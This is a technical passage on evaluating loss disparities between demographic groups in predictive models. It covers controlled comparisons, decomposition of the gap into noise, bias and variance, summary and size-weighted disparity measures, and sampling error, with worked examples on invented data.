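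Even the best possible model can perform differently across groups in each of these settings. With perfect probabilities, a person's expected loss still depends on how uncertain their outcome is, and groups differ in how uncertain their members' outcomes are. Suppose everyone has a risk of either 2% or 40%, and the model knows which. The expected log loss is 0.098 for a low-risk person and 0.673 for a high-risk person. If 10% of one group and 60% of another are high-risk, the group losses are 0.156 and 0.443. The second group's loss is 2.8 times the first's, although neither group has any excess loss.

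The settings also determine whether the model needs group membership as an input. Under covariate shift, group membership doesn't improve predictions, because the other inputs already determine the risk. In the other settings, people with the same inputs can have different risks in different groups. The best model without group membership then averages the groups' risks, which can leave each group with some excess loss.

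### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend supplementing the ordinary comparison with a controlled one. To find out whether a group's inputs explain its loss, an evaluator reweights the whole population so that its inputs have the same distribution as the group's. The evaluator then subtracts the reweighted population's loss from the group's actual loss:

$$T_a = L_a - \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\text{with}\qquad w_i = P(\text{group } a \mid v_i)$$

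Here $v_i$ is person $i$'s value of the control variable, and $w_i$ is the probability that someone with that value belongs to group $a$. If $T_a$ is zero, the control variable accounts for the difference between the group and the population.

In the example above, suppose the two groups are equal in size. The group with more high-risk people then contains 86% of all high-risk people and 31% of all low-risk people. Using these percentages as weights raises the high-risk share of the population from 35% to 60%. The reweighted loss is 0.443, which equals the group's own loss, so $T_a$ is zero. The evaluator could instead reweight the group to resemble the population, but that requires dividing by the probabilities, which can give a few unusual people very large weights.

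There are three natural control variables, and each has its own interpretation:

- **The inputs** account for the difference under covariate shift. This is true of any model that doesn't use group membership, and of the best possible model that does.
- **The outcome** accounts for the difference under label shift, provided the model doesn't use group membership.
- **The model's score** accounts for the difference if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group. The best possible model that uses group membership always meets this condition.

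If a difference between groups remains after controlling for the score, the same score, such as 0.2, corresponds to different risks in different groups. The remaining difference is more informative than the raw gap because it reflects a fault in the model's scores.

Pfohl and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated data with two groups, training each model on 50,000 examples and testing it on 20,000. Controlling for the inputs removed the difference in log loss only under covariate shift or when the inputs almost revealed group membership. Controlling for the outcome removed it only under label shift, and only for models that were not given group membership. These results confirm the mathematics, but the researchers generated the data to satisfy their own assumptions.

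They then used Californian census records to predict, for six racial and ethnic groups, whether people had incomes above $50,000 and whether people with low incomes were enrolled in public health insurance. In the records, 50% of White people and 20% of Hispanic people had incomes above $50,000. A model that predicted only the share of each group with such incomes would have a log loss of 0.693 for White people and 0.500 for Hispanic people, so White people, the largest group in the data, would look worse served.

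Inputs such as education, occupation and working hours explained more of the differences for income than the available inputs did for insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance inputs also improved predictions for nearly every group, so the original inputs were missing something that affects enrolment and differs between groups.

In the income model, the same score corresponded to a different chance of a high income in the "Other" group than in the population. This group contained 8,910 people, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Training a separate model for each group fixed this, but adding group membership to the shared model did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group's small share of the data may be the reason.

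### When controlled comparisons mislead

A controlled comparison can miss a poor fit that raises one group's loss more than the other's. Suppose the model in the example predicts a risk of 5% for every high-risk person, whose true risk is 40%. The loss rises from 0.156 to 0.211 in one group and from 0.443 to 0.777 in the other. The excess loss is 0.06 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, because the second has six times as many high-risk people. But $T_a$ is still zero after controlling for the inputs, since the model makes the same error for high-risk people in both groups.

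Controlling for the score doesn't reveal the problem either, because a score of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 40% in both groups. Comparing predicted risks with actual frequencies would reveal this error, but a model can pass that check and still have excess loss, for example by predicting only the prevalence.

Controlling for the inputs is also uninformative if they reveal which group someone belongs to. Hardly anyone outside the group then has similar inputs, so the reweighted population consists almost entirely of the group itself. Medical images can have this problem. Gaur and colleagues report that the developers of Sybil, a model that estimates lung cancer risk from chest scans, showed that it could accurately classify a person's sex from a scan.

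Gaur and colleagues instead controlled for clinical factors one at a time. Sybil ranked a scan with cancer above one without cancer 88% of the time for women and 81% of the time for men. They divided the scans by each of the ten factors that differed most between the sexes, such as past work in hazardous jobs without a mask, and repeated the comparison. The disparity lost statistical significance only when they divided people by height, which they don't consider a clinical explanation. They concluded that the disparity was unfair under the ethical framework they had adopted. Unmeasured factors, or several measured ones in combination, could still explain the disparity, so the evidence for a fault in Sybil is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

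Biased selection is a more serious problem because it can invalidate both the ordinary and the controlled comparison. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data in one group and a 25% chance in the other, while people without the outcome had an 80% chance in both. If the true risk is 40% in both groups, the recorded risks are 29% and 17%. A model that predicts those figures looks perfect on the recorded data but underestimates the risk in both groups, especially the second.

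An evaluator can't tell whether a gap in the data also holds in the whole population without knowing how people entered the data. Khani and Liang give the example of loan records, which contain only applicants whom a lender approved. If the lender approved members of one group only when they were certain to repay, a model could have perfect accuracy for that group in the records and still fail on new applicants. Selection is less harmful when it depends only on the model's inputs, because the best possible model for the selected data is then still correct for the whole population.

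### Splitting a gap into noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues divide a group's loss by cause. Imagine training the same type of model many times, each time on a new random sample. For squared error, the group's average loss is the sum of three parts:

- **Noise** is the loss of the best possible model.
- **Bias** is the mean squared difference between the model's average prediction and the best possible one. It is large when the type of model is too simple for the group, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.
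- **Variance** measures how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. It usually falls as the training set grows.

If $N$, $B$ and $V$ are these parts, the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

$$|L_0 - L_1| = |(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)|$$

The excess loss is the sum of bias and variance. A similar formula holds for error rates, except that variance can reduce the error where the model's usual decision is wrong. In those cases, an unusual training sample may lead the model to the right decision.

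The three differences can cancel, so the absence of a gap isn't proof of equal service either. In this invented example, both groups have the same squared error:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Group 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Group 1's outcomes are easier to predict, but the model's predictions don't benefit from this. An evaluator can estimate variance by retraining the model on resampled data. Separating noise from bias is much harder, for the reasons given above.

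### Too few training examples

A **learning curve** shows how a model's loss changes as its training set grows. Developers can plot one for each group to estimate how much of a gap more data would remove. When Chen and colleagues increased the training set for the income task from 1,000 people to 10,000, the difference between women's and men's miss rates fell by 40%. They estimated that a difference of about 0.04 would remain with unlimited data. In another task, predicting book ratings from reviews, the squared error was 0.36 for female authors and 0.22 for male authors. Their curves suggested that collecting more reviews from the less represented gender could close this gap.

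A group can also benefit from other groups' data. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, therefore model a group's loss as

$$L_g \approx \frac{A_g}{n_g^{\,p_g}} + \frac{B_g}{n^{\,q_g}} + C_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and $n$ is the number from all groups. The constant $C_g$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The other constants determine how much each kind of data helps.

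How much a group's own data helped varied greatly between tasks. For a model that sorted photographs of animals and vehicles, $p_g$ for animals was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would cut the first term by 66%. For women in the income data, $p_g$ was 0.018, and ten times as many women would cut it by only 4%. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading too much into such estimates, because a range of values for $p_g$ can fit the same data.

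Their formula also implies that representing groups in proportion to their size may not minimise even the overall loss. If the groups differ only in size and $p_g$ is 0.5, a group with 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the training data. But it is difficult to find the right share from a small initial sample. In ten trials with book reviews, the share recommended for one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

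Under-representation is often a plausible explanation for a gap, but it needs testing. Sybil performed better for women although 58% of its training data came from men. In Chen and colleagues' model of deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest loss, although they were 3.4% of the total and White patients were 71%. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied each group's share of the training data in several settings and found existing explanations of the effect unreliable, including the idea that under-represented groups benefit from a larger share.

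*Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes a more direct test. Researchers trained a chest X-ray model only on women, and it still performed worse for women than for men on some conditions, including collapsed lungs. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain the gap. The review also cites an analysis suggesting that biological differences may not be the main cause of such gaps, and that incorrect diagnoses in the data or differences in image quality may contribute.

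### A shared model that fits one group poorly

If the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between groups, a shared model may fit the larger group well and the smaller one poorly. More data of the same kind won't necessarily help, because the model is too simple to represent both relationships.

Separate models remove this conflict, but each has less data to learn from. They corrected the scores of the "Other" group in the Californian data, but Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate models increased both groups' error rates. Separating the groups therefore helps only if it reduces bias more than it increases variance.

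Data from unrelated sources can also make the fit worse. Rolf and colleagues trained a model on images from several studies to recognise skin cancer. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 images and contained no cancers. Removing it improved performance on the remaining studies.

### Noisy inputs

Inputs that are less accurate for one group, such as poorer recordings, make that group's outcomes harder to predict. Khani and Liang showed that noise in the inputs can create a gap even when everyone's inputs are equally noisy and the training data are unlimited.

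A university might use a model to predict students' ability from an exam that measures it with random error. The model does best by moving its predictions towards the overall average, because an extreme result is partly luck. It then underestimates a group whose true average is high and overestimates one whose average is low. The error is larger for the group further from the overall average, which is usually the smaller one.

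In their example, average ability is 1 in a larger group and 4 in a group half its size, with variances of 0.5 and 1. The exam error has a variance of 1 for everyone. (One passage in the paper reverses the group sizes, but its fitted line requires these.) Their formulas give the following results for a linear model:

| | Without group membership | With group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, larger group | 0.64 | 0.34 |
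| Squared error, smaller group | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Loss gap | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Difference in average prediction for people of equal ability | 0 | 1.8 |

Giving the model each student's group reduces both groups' errors and the gap between them. But two equally able students from different groups then receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average.

Khani and Liang distinguish two measures. **Statistical loss discrepancy** is the loss gap between groups. **Counterfactual loss discrepancy** is how much a person's expected loss would change, on average, if they belonged to the other group but had the same true characteristics. Adding group membership as a feature lowers the statistical discrepancy but raises the counterfactual one. The counterfactual measure is hard to apply to real people, because nobody observes their true characteristics. Some researchers also object that it makes no sense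 to imagine changing someone's race or sex while keeping everything else the same.

Using group membership has another drawback. If the groups' average abilities later become equal, a model that doesn't use membership immediately stops underestimating one group relative to the other, but a model that uses it continues to apply the old difference. Retraining the second model on the original data and $K$ new batches of the same size still leaves about $1/(K+1)$ of the disparity.

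When Khani and Liang added noise to real data, the gap in squared error grew for crime rates in US communities, where the groups had very different characteristics. It didn't grow between women and men in law school data, where the groups were similar. More data or a separate model for each group wouldn't solve the problem, so they suggest measuring the same input repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it.

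### Unavoidable error still affects people

Suppose the lowest achievable losses in the invented data set were 0.19 for the younger half and 0.38 for the older half. The model's excess losses would be only 0.01 and 0.02, and its developers could reasonably say they had used the available information well. But the predictions would still be much less reliable for older people. If doctors used those predictions to choose treatments, the resulting mistakes would be just as harmful as mistakes caused by a bad model.

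The error is also unavoidable only with the current inputs, which people chose and could change. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their expected losses only by using new information or by having more bias or variance than the best possible model. They therefore recommend looking for better inputs before accepting less accurate predictions for anyone.

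To decide what else to measure about people, researchers can look for the kinds of people for whom the disparity is especially large. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the income model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. More detailed categories of managerial work might therefore reduce the gap. In the intensive-care data, error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so it makes sense to look for additional clinical information about these patients.

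Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can subject a group to more surveillance or bypass people's consent. They also warn that more examples won't help if the data don't measure what they are supposed to.

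## How should losses from several groups be combined?

Five ethnic groups have ten pairwise loss gaps, which is a lot to compare across several models. Lum and colleagues point out that even a chart becomes hard to judge by eye when there are dozens of groups, such as speakers of different languages. To choose a summary measure, an evaluator has to decide whether it should be absolute or relative, whether to give larger groups more weight, and what to compare each group with. *Monitoring subnational regional inequalities in health* classifies eleven measures by these three choices.

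### The main summary measures

Let $K$ be the number of groups and $\bar L$ the average of their losses, with every group weighted equally. The table shows seven common measures calculated on the invented data set.

| Summary measure | Formula | Type | Sex | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | $\max L_g - \min L_g$ | Absolute | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Largest over smallest | $\max L_g / \min L_g$ | Relative | 1.07 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
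| Largest deviation from the mean | $\max \lvert L_g - \bar L \rvert$ | Absolute | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.066 |
| Mean absolute deviation | $\frac{1}{K}\sum \lvert L_g - \bar L \rvert$ | Absolute | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| Variance | $\frac{1}{K}\sum (L_g - \bar L)^2$ | Absolute, in squared units | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0015 |
| Generalised entropy, $\alpha = 2$ | $\frac{1}{2K}\sum \left[(L_g/\bar L)^2 - 1\right]$ | Relative | 0.0006 | 0.0556 | 0.0064 |
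| Worst-group loss | $\max L_g$ | A level, not a disparity | 0.310 | 0.400 | 0.410 |

The first three measures depend on one or two extreme groups. If the losses of groups B, C and D all rose to group E's 0.410, the largest gap would still be 0.120, although 1,900 more people would be in groups with a loss as high as group E's. The mean absolute deviation would rise from 0.029 to 0.038.

The variance also uses every group, but squaring gives more weight to groups far from the mean. Group E accounts for 46% of the total absolute deviation but 58% of the total squared deviation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in the same units as the loss. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) computes the variance by dividing by the number of groups, as the table does, while Lum and colleagues divide by one less. With only two groups, dividing by one less doubles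 the variance.

**Generalised entropy** is a family of measures from research on economic inequality:

$$\text{GE}_\alpha = \frac{1}{K\alpha(\alpha-1)}\sum_g\left[\left(\frac{L_g}{\bar L}\right)^{\alpha} - 1\right]$$

The evaluator chooses $\alpha$, which can't be 0 or 1 in this formula. Higher values make the measure more sensitive to groups with high losses. At $\alpha = 2$, the measure is half the variance divided by the squared mean. According to Lum and colleagues, IBM's and LinkedIn's fairness toolkits both use generalised entropy.

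Worst-group loss is the only measure in the table that ranks ethnicity above age, because group E's loss of 0.410 is slightly higher than the older half's 0.400. Developers can't improve it by making the model worse for other groups. But it would be 0.410 whether every other group's loss was 0.05 or 0.41, so it should be reported with a measure of disparity. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) does the same for accuracy, reporting the lowest group accuracy with the difference between the highest and the lowest.

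None of the seven measures accounts for any natural order among the groups, such as age bands or education levels. Harper and colleagues give an example with smoking among US women. In 1965, smoking was more common among women with more education, but by 1983 it was more common among those with less. The concentration index, which uses the order of the groups, fell from 0.07 to −0.07. A measure that ignored the order rose by about 20% but did not show the reversal.

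### What should each group be compared with?

An evaluator can compare a group with the best-served group, with the overall loss, or with everyone outside the group. The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose group $g$ has a share $p$ of the population and a loss of $L_g$, and everyone else has an average loss of $L_{\text{rest}}$. The overall loss is

$$L = pL_g + (1-p)L_{\text{rest}}$$

Subtracting this from $L_g$ gives

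$$L_g - L = (1-p)(L_g - L_{\text{rest}})$$

The distance between a group's loss and the overall loss equals the distance between the group's loss and everyone else's, multiplied by the share of people outside the group. The two distances are almost equal for a group with 1% of the population, but for a group with 80%, the distance from the overall loss is only a fifth of the distance from everyone else's.

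| Group | Share | Minus best group's loss | Minus overall loss | Minus everyone else's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0 | −0.010 | −0.050 |
| B | 10% | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| C | 6% | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| D | 3% | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| E | 1% | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.111 |

A large majority's loss will always look close to the overall loss, because the majority largely determines it. This can hide a serious disparity. If 95% of people had a loss of 0.31 and the other 5% had a loss of 0.11, the overall loss would be 0.30. The majority's loss would be nearly three times the minority's but only 0.01 above the overall loss, so an evaluator who looked only for groups well above the overall loss would find none.

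Comparing each group with the overall figure is common. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) does this and takes the largest difference over all groups. Comparing a group with everyone else better describes how differently the model performs for that group, because the group's own loss doesn't affect the reference point.

The best group's loss is a natural reference point for asking how much better the model could be for the others, though it may not be achievable for them if their outcomes are harder to predict. Weighting each group's distance from the best group by size gives a simple result:

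$$\sum_g p_g(L_g - L_{\text{best}}) = L - L_{\text{best}}$$

The overall loss would fall by 0.100 if every age group had the loss of the best age group. The same calculation gives 0.010 for both sex and ethnicity. By this measure, the disparity between ethnic groups is no larger than the disparity between women and men, although the largest gap between ethnic groups is six times as wide.

Evaluators also use less obvious reference points. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a test of face verification, uses the geometric mean of all the groups' false match rates, as NIST does in one of its measures, partly because a single very low rate changes that mean less than it changes the minimum. Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor (2022), in *Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, call the choice of reference point a normative decision and mention fixed targets as another option. With a target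 of 0.36, the older half and group E would fail whatever the model's loss on the other groups.

Measures with the same name can use different reference points. Harper and colleagues calculate an "index of disparity" from the best group's rate, while the CDC uses the overall rate, as do Schlotheuber and Hosseinpoor. With equal weights for the five ethnic groups, the index is 19% by the first definition and 16% by the second.

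### Weighting groups by size

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) multiply the distance between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. A model is fair by their definition if this product stays below a chosen limit for every group. They say that weighting by group size is necessary for statistical estimation, so it doesn't imply that small groups matter less morally.

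Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, generalise this to any loss and any weights. Their measure is

$$\text{MWLD}(w) = \max_g \; w(g)\,\lvert L_g - L\rvert$$

where $w(g)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Giving a weight of 1 to a few chosen groups and 0 to all others produces an ordinary comparison of those groups with the overall loss. A weight of 1 for every group above a minimum size protects large groups without a list of them. Khani and colleagues concentrate on weights that depend smoothly on size:

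$$w(g) = p_g^{\,k}$$

With $k = 0$, all groups have equal weight. With $k = 1$, a group's weight is its share of the population, as in Kearns and colleagues' definition. The choice of $k$ determines which of the five ethnic groups has the highest score.

| Group | $k = 0$ | $k = 1/2$ | $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.0089 | **0.0080** |
| B | 0.030 | 0.0095 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.040 | 0.0098 | 0.0024 |
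| D | 0.050 | 0.0087 | 0.0015 |
| E | **0.110** | **0.0110** | 0.0011 |

At $k = 1$, the worst-served group scores lowest and the best-served group scores highest. Group A's score still reflects a real disparity, because at $k = 1$ a group always has the same score as everyone outside it combined. Groups B to E together contain 20% of the people and have a loss 0.040 above the overall loss, so they also score 0.0080.

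A limit on the measure limits how far each group's loss can be from the overall loss, since $\lvert L_g - L\rvert$ can't exceed $\text{MWLD}(w)/w(g)$. If the measure is 0.01 and $k$ is 1, the loss for a group with half the population must be within 0.02 of the overall loss, but the loss for a group with 1% of the population can differ by up to 1.00. With $k = 1/2$, these limits are 0.014 and 0.10, so the small group is much better protected.

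The measure also shows how much the overall loss could rise if the population changed. At $k = 1/2$, group E has a weight of 0.1. If its share rose from 1% to 10%, the overall loss would rise from 0.300 to 0.310. This increase is within the limit of 0.011 implied by the group's score.

### Why equal weights fail for all possible groups

Khani and colleagues take the maximum over every possible group, including groups that no demographic category describes. They prove that no method can reliably estimate this maximum from a sample if all groups have equal weight.

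Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and every group's loss in some population is less than 0.5 from the overall loss. Now replace one person in a million with someone from one of two new groups, equally common, whose losses are 0 and 1. At least one of these groups must differ from the overall loss by 0.5 or more, so the maximum difference is now at least 0.5. But a sample of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of containing no one from either group. It would then look just like a sample from the original population, and no estimator could distinguish the two populations. The same argument works for larger samples if the new groups are rarer.

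Kearns and colleagues note that if any set of people can count as a group, any imperfect model is unfair to the group whose outcomes it got wrong.

Weights that shrink with size solve this problem. A tiny group's score is then close to zero whatever its loss, and larger groups have enough people in the sample for a reasonable estimate. For losses between 0 and 1 and $k$ above 0 and up to 1, Khani and colleagues prove that the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the sample size satisfies

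$$n \ge \frac{C\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{\,2 + 2/k}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. To halve the error under this guarantee, an evaluator needs 16 times as many people at $k = 1$, 64 times as many at $k = 1/2$ and 1,024 times as many at $k = 1/4$. These sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary. In the researchers' tests of logistic regression models, the measure also differed more between training and test data when $k$ was smaller.

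The calculation is fast because the group with the highest score always consists of everyone whose loss is above some cut-off or everyone whose loss is below it. A computer can therefore sort people by loss and try each cut-off. However, the people in the resulting group may have nothing in common except how well the model predicted their outcomes.

The impossibility result doesn't apply to a short list of groups fixed in advance, so it is not a reason to weight such groups by size. For example, an evaluator can give equal weight to five ethnic groups if each has enough people in the test data.

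### The link to variance

At $k = 1/2$, the measure is closely related to the variance of individual losses. Divide the population into one group and everyone else. The variance between the two parts is $p(1-p)(L_g - L_{\text{rest}})^2$, which by the earlier formula equals $p(L_g - L)^2/(1-p)$. It can't exceed the variance of individual losses, and it is at least $p(L_g - L)^2$. Taking square roots gives

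$$\sqrt{p}\,\lvert L_g - L\rvert \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)}$$

This holds for every group, so it also holds for the maximum. Khani and colleagues prove a limit in the other direction too. If $M$ is the measure at $k = 1/2$ and losses are between 0 and 1, then

$$M \le \sqrt{\text{Var}(\ell)} \le M\sqrt{2 - 4\ln M}$$

For example, if $M$ is 0.10, the standard deviation of individual losses must be between 0.10 and 0.33. Reducing the variance of individual losses therefore limits how far any large group's loss can be from the overall loss.

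For groups defined by chosen attributes, they propose the **coarse loss variance**, which is the variance of the group losses with group sizes as weights:

$$\sum_g p_g(L_g - L)^2$$

Using this measure as a penalty in training roughly halved it on four data sets, while the average loss rose by about 1–2%. The measure was calculated separately for people with and without the outcome, so that the penalty didn't push the losses of these two sets of people together.

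The coarse loss variance across the five ethnic groups is 0.000462. Its square root, 0.0215, is a standard deviation weighted by group size. The table compares it with measures that ignore group size.

| | Sex | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
| Standard deviation, equal weights | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.039 |
| Standard deviation, weighted by size | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.0215 |

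When there are two groups of equal size, both standard deviations are half the gap. For ethnicity, the weighted standard deviation is less than a fifth of the largest gap, because 80% of people are in group A, whose loss is only 0.010 from the overall loss. The ethnic disparity is 60% as large as the age disparity when measured by the largest gap, 39% as large by the unweighted standard deviation and 22% as large by the weighted one.

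The measures would also respond very differently to an improvement for group E. If its loss fell from 0.410 to group A's 0.290, the largest gap would halve to 0.060 and the unweighted standard deviation would fall by 35%, but the weighted one would fall by only 14%, to 0.018.

### Equal concern for people or for groups

If groups have equal weights, each person in group E counts 80 times as much as each person in group A. Harper and colleagues describe a similar imbalance between US counties, where equal weights would make each of the roughly 20,000 people in Lamoille County, Vermont, count 500 times as much as each of the 10 million in Los Angeles County. They present this as an argument for weighting by size, since counties matter only because of the people who live in them. Another argument is that if a minority triples in size, it seems reasonable for its share of the measure to grow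 as well.

The argument for weighting groups equally is that if someone has already decided that equality between ethnic groups is important, it is unclear why a disadvantage should matter less because the group is small. Harper and colleagues compare equal weighting to the US Senate, which gives states equal weight, and weighting by group size to the House of Representatives, which gives individuals equal weight.

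They use life expectancy in US counties to show how much weighting can matter. Between 1969–73 and 1999–2003, an unweighted measure of inequality rose by 21.2%, while a weighted one fell by 10.4%. This is weak evidence about weighting itself, because the two measures also differ in other ways. The unweighted one uses distances from the county with the highest life expectancy, while the weighted one uses logarithms and the population average. The highest life expectancy rose by 11 years, from 85.0 to 96.1, while the unweighted county average implied by their results rose by only about 6. Without that unusually large rise in the highest value, the unweighted measure would have fallen too.

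For model losses, whether to weight groups by size depends on the purpose of the measurement. A size-weighted measure shows how much the loss varies with group membership across the whole population. It is a poor way to check whether a model neglects a small group, because a group with 1% of the people has little influence on it. Developers usually train models to minimise average loss, which already gives small groups little influence, and a size-weighted measure repeats that emphasis on large groups. Equal weights or the worst-group loss are better for that check, although they are more sensitive to noisy estimates from small groups and so tend to exaggerate disparities.

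### Merging categories can hide a disparity

Howard and colleagues illustrate their warning about merging groups with an example in which three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, giving a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups makes the counts 10 and 10, and the coefficient falls to 0. They therefore want evaluators to report the size of each group too.

Their example uses error counts, but their face recognition measure uses error rates, which behave differently when groups are merged. If each of the three groups had 100 people, the rates would be 5%, 5% and 10%. Merging the first two would leave rates of 5% and 10%, and the coefficient would rise to 0.33. Merging can still erase a disparity in rates if one merged group is above average and the other is below. For example, three equal groups with rates of 5%, 15% and 10% also have a coefficient of 0.33, but merging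 the first two leaves both groups at 10%, and the coefficient falls to 0.

A merged group's loss is the size-weighted average of the original losses, so merging can never increase the difference between the highest and lowest loss. Merging can't increase the size-weighted standard deviation either, but it often reduces the standard deviation much less than it reduces that difference. Merging ethnic groups B to E has the following effects.

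| | Five groups | A and "not A" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.120 | 0.050 | −58% |
| Standard deviation, equal weights | 0.039 | 0.025 | −36% |
| Standard deviation, weighted by size | 0.0215 | 0.020 | −7% |

A practical advantage of weighting groups by size is that splitting a group whose members all have the same loss doesn't change the measure. By contrast, dividing group A into ten regional groups, each with a loss of 0.290, would lower the unweighted standard deviation from 0.039 to 0.035, even though the model's predictions would be the same.

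Examining one attribute at a time also merges groups. Kearns and colleagues imagine a model that gives a positive decision to every Black man and every White woman, and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, women, men, Black people and White people all receive positive decisions at a rate of 50%, but the rate for Black women and White men is zero.

Broad categories may still be useful in training. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) studied "Asian Pacific Islander", a category that combines disparate groups. The researchers always tested models on the most detailed groups available, but training with those groups didn't always give the smallest difference in true positive rates. On one data set, the model with the smallest maximum difference (0.03) was trained with only two Asian Pacific Islander groups. The researchers suggest that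 models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data. Developers can therefore merge groups in training and still evaluate them separately.

*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) divides a continuous attribute, such as skin tone, into the groups that maximise the variance of their differences from the overall rate. This can reveal a disparity that conventional categories hide. But if an evaluator chooses the groups and measures the disparity on the same data, the result will usually be too large, as it is when researchers try several age cut-offs and keep the one with the largest disparity. Measuring the disparity on a separate test set avoids this problem.

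## How much of a measured gap is sampling error?

A test set is a sample of the people a model might serve, so another sample from the same population would give somewhat different group losses. This sampling error can hide a real disparity or create a false one, but on average it makes measured disparities too large, especially when some groups are small.

### Standard errors of a loss, a gap and a ratio

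The **standard error** of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone drew the test set again. If the individual losses in group $g$ have a standard deviation of $s_g$, the standard error of the group loss is

$$\text{SE}(L_g) = \frac{s_g}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) derives this formula in terms of the variance, which is the standard error squared. The variance is inversely proportional to group size, so halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

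Two groups with no members in common have independent sampling errors, so the standard error of the difference between their losses is

$$\text{SE}(L_a - L_b) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(L_a)^2 + \text{SE}(L_b)^2}$$

For a ratio, it is easier to work with the log ratio, whose standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}\left(\ln\frac{L_a}{L_b}\right) \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}(L_a)}{L_a}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}(L_b)}{L_b}\right)^2}$$

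A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. To get an interval for the ratio, an evaluator calculates the interval for the log ratio and exponentiates both ends.

If individual losses in the invented data set have a standard deviation of 0.6 in every group, the standard error of the mean loss is 0.007 for the 8,000 people in group A and 0.060 for the 100 people in group E.

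| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.020 | 0.012 | −0.004 to 0.044 | 1.07 | 0.99 to 1.16 |
| Older and younger half | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.176 to 0.224 | 2.00 | 1.82 to 2.19 |
| Groups E and A | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.002 to 0.238 | 1.41 | 1.06 to 1.89 |

The age gap is much larger than its sampling error. The interval for the sex gap includes zero, so these data don't establish which sex has the higher loss. The gap between groups E and A could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from group E, so testing more people from group A would hardly reduce it.

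An interval that includes zero can also include large gaps, so it isn't evidence of equality. *P-WIN deployment* tested a model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. The model caught 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The paper called the model fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). But the intervals for the two groups are consistent with a difference of anywhere from about zero to 50 percentage points, so the test was too small to support that claim.

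These formulas assume that group means are roughly normally distributed. A few very large log losses can make that assumption poor for a group of 100. For an error rate or accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) calls this formula unreliable when the sample is small or $p$ is close to 0 or 1. In an extreme case, the model in *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* was right about all four patients aged 40 or over, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. Whittle and colleagues suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two successes and two failures before calculating. The estimate becomes 6 out of 8, or 75%, with a very wide interval. The Crohn's disease researchers sensibly drew no conclusion about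 fairness.

Another option is the **bootstrap**, which draws many new samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) used 5,000 such samples for each result, including those for a group of 42 people. The model stayed the same throughout, so the intervals reflect which people happened to be in the test set but not how much retraining would change the results. Measuring that would require retraining the model several times.

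### Choosing the groups after seeing the results

Groups A and E are in the table because they had the lowest and highest losses of five, and a group is more likely to have an extreme result when sampling error has pushed it in that direction. The interval for the gap between them therefore makes the gap look more certain than it is. It would be valid if someone had chosen those two groups in advance.

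The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Five groups make ten pairs, so the interval has to extend 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. It then runs from −0.049 to 0.289 and includes zero.
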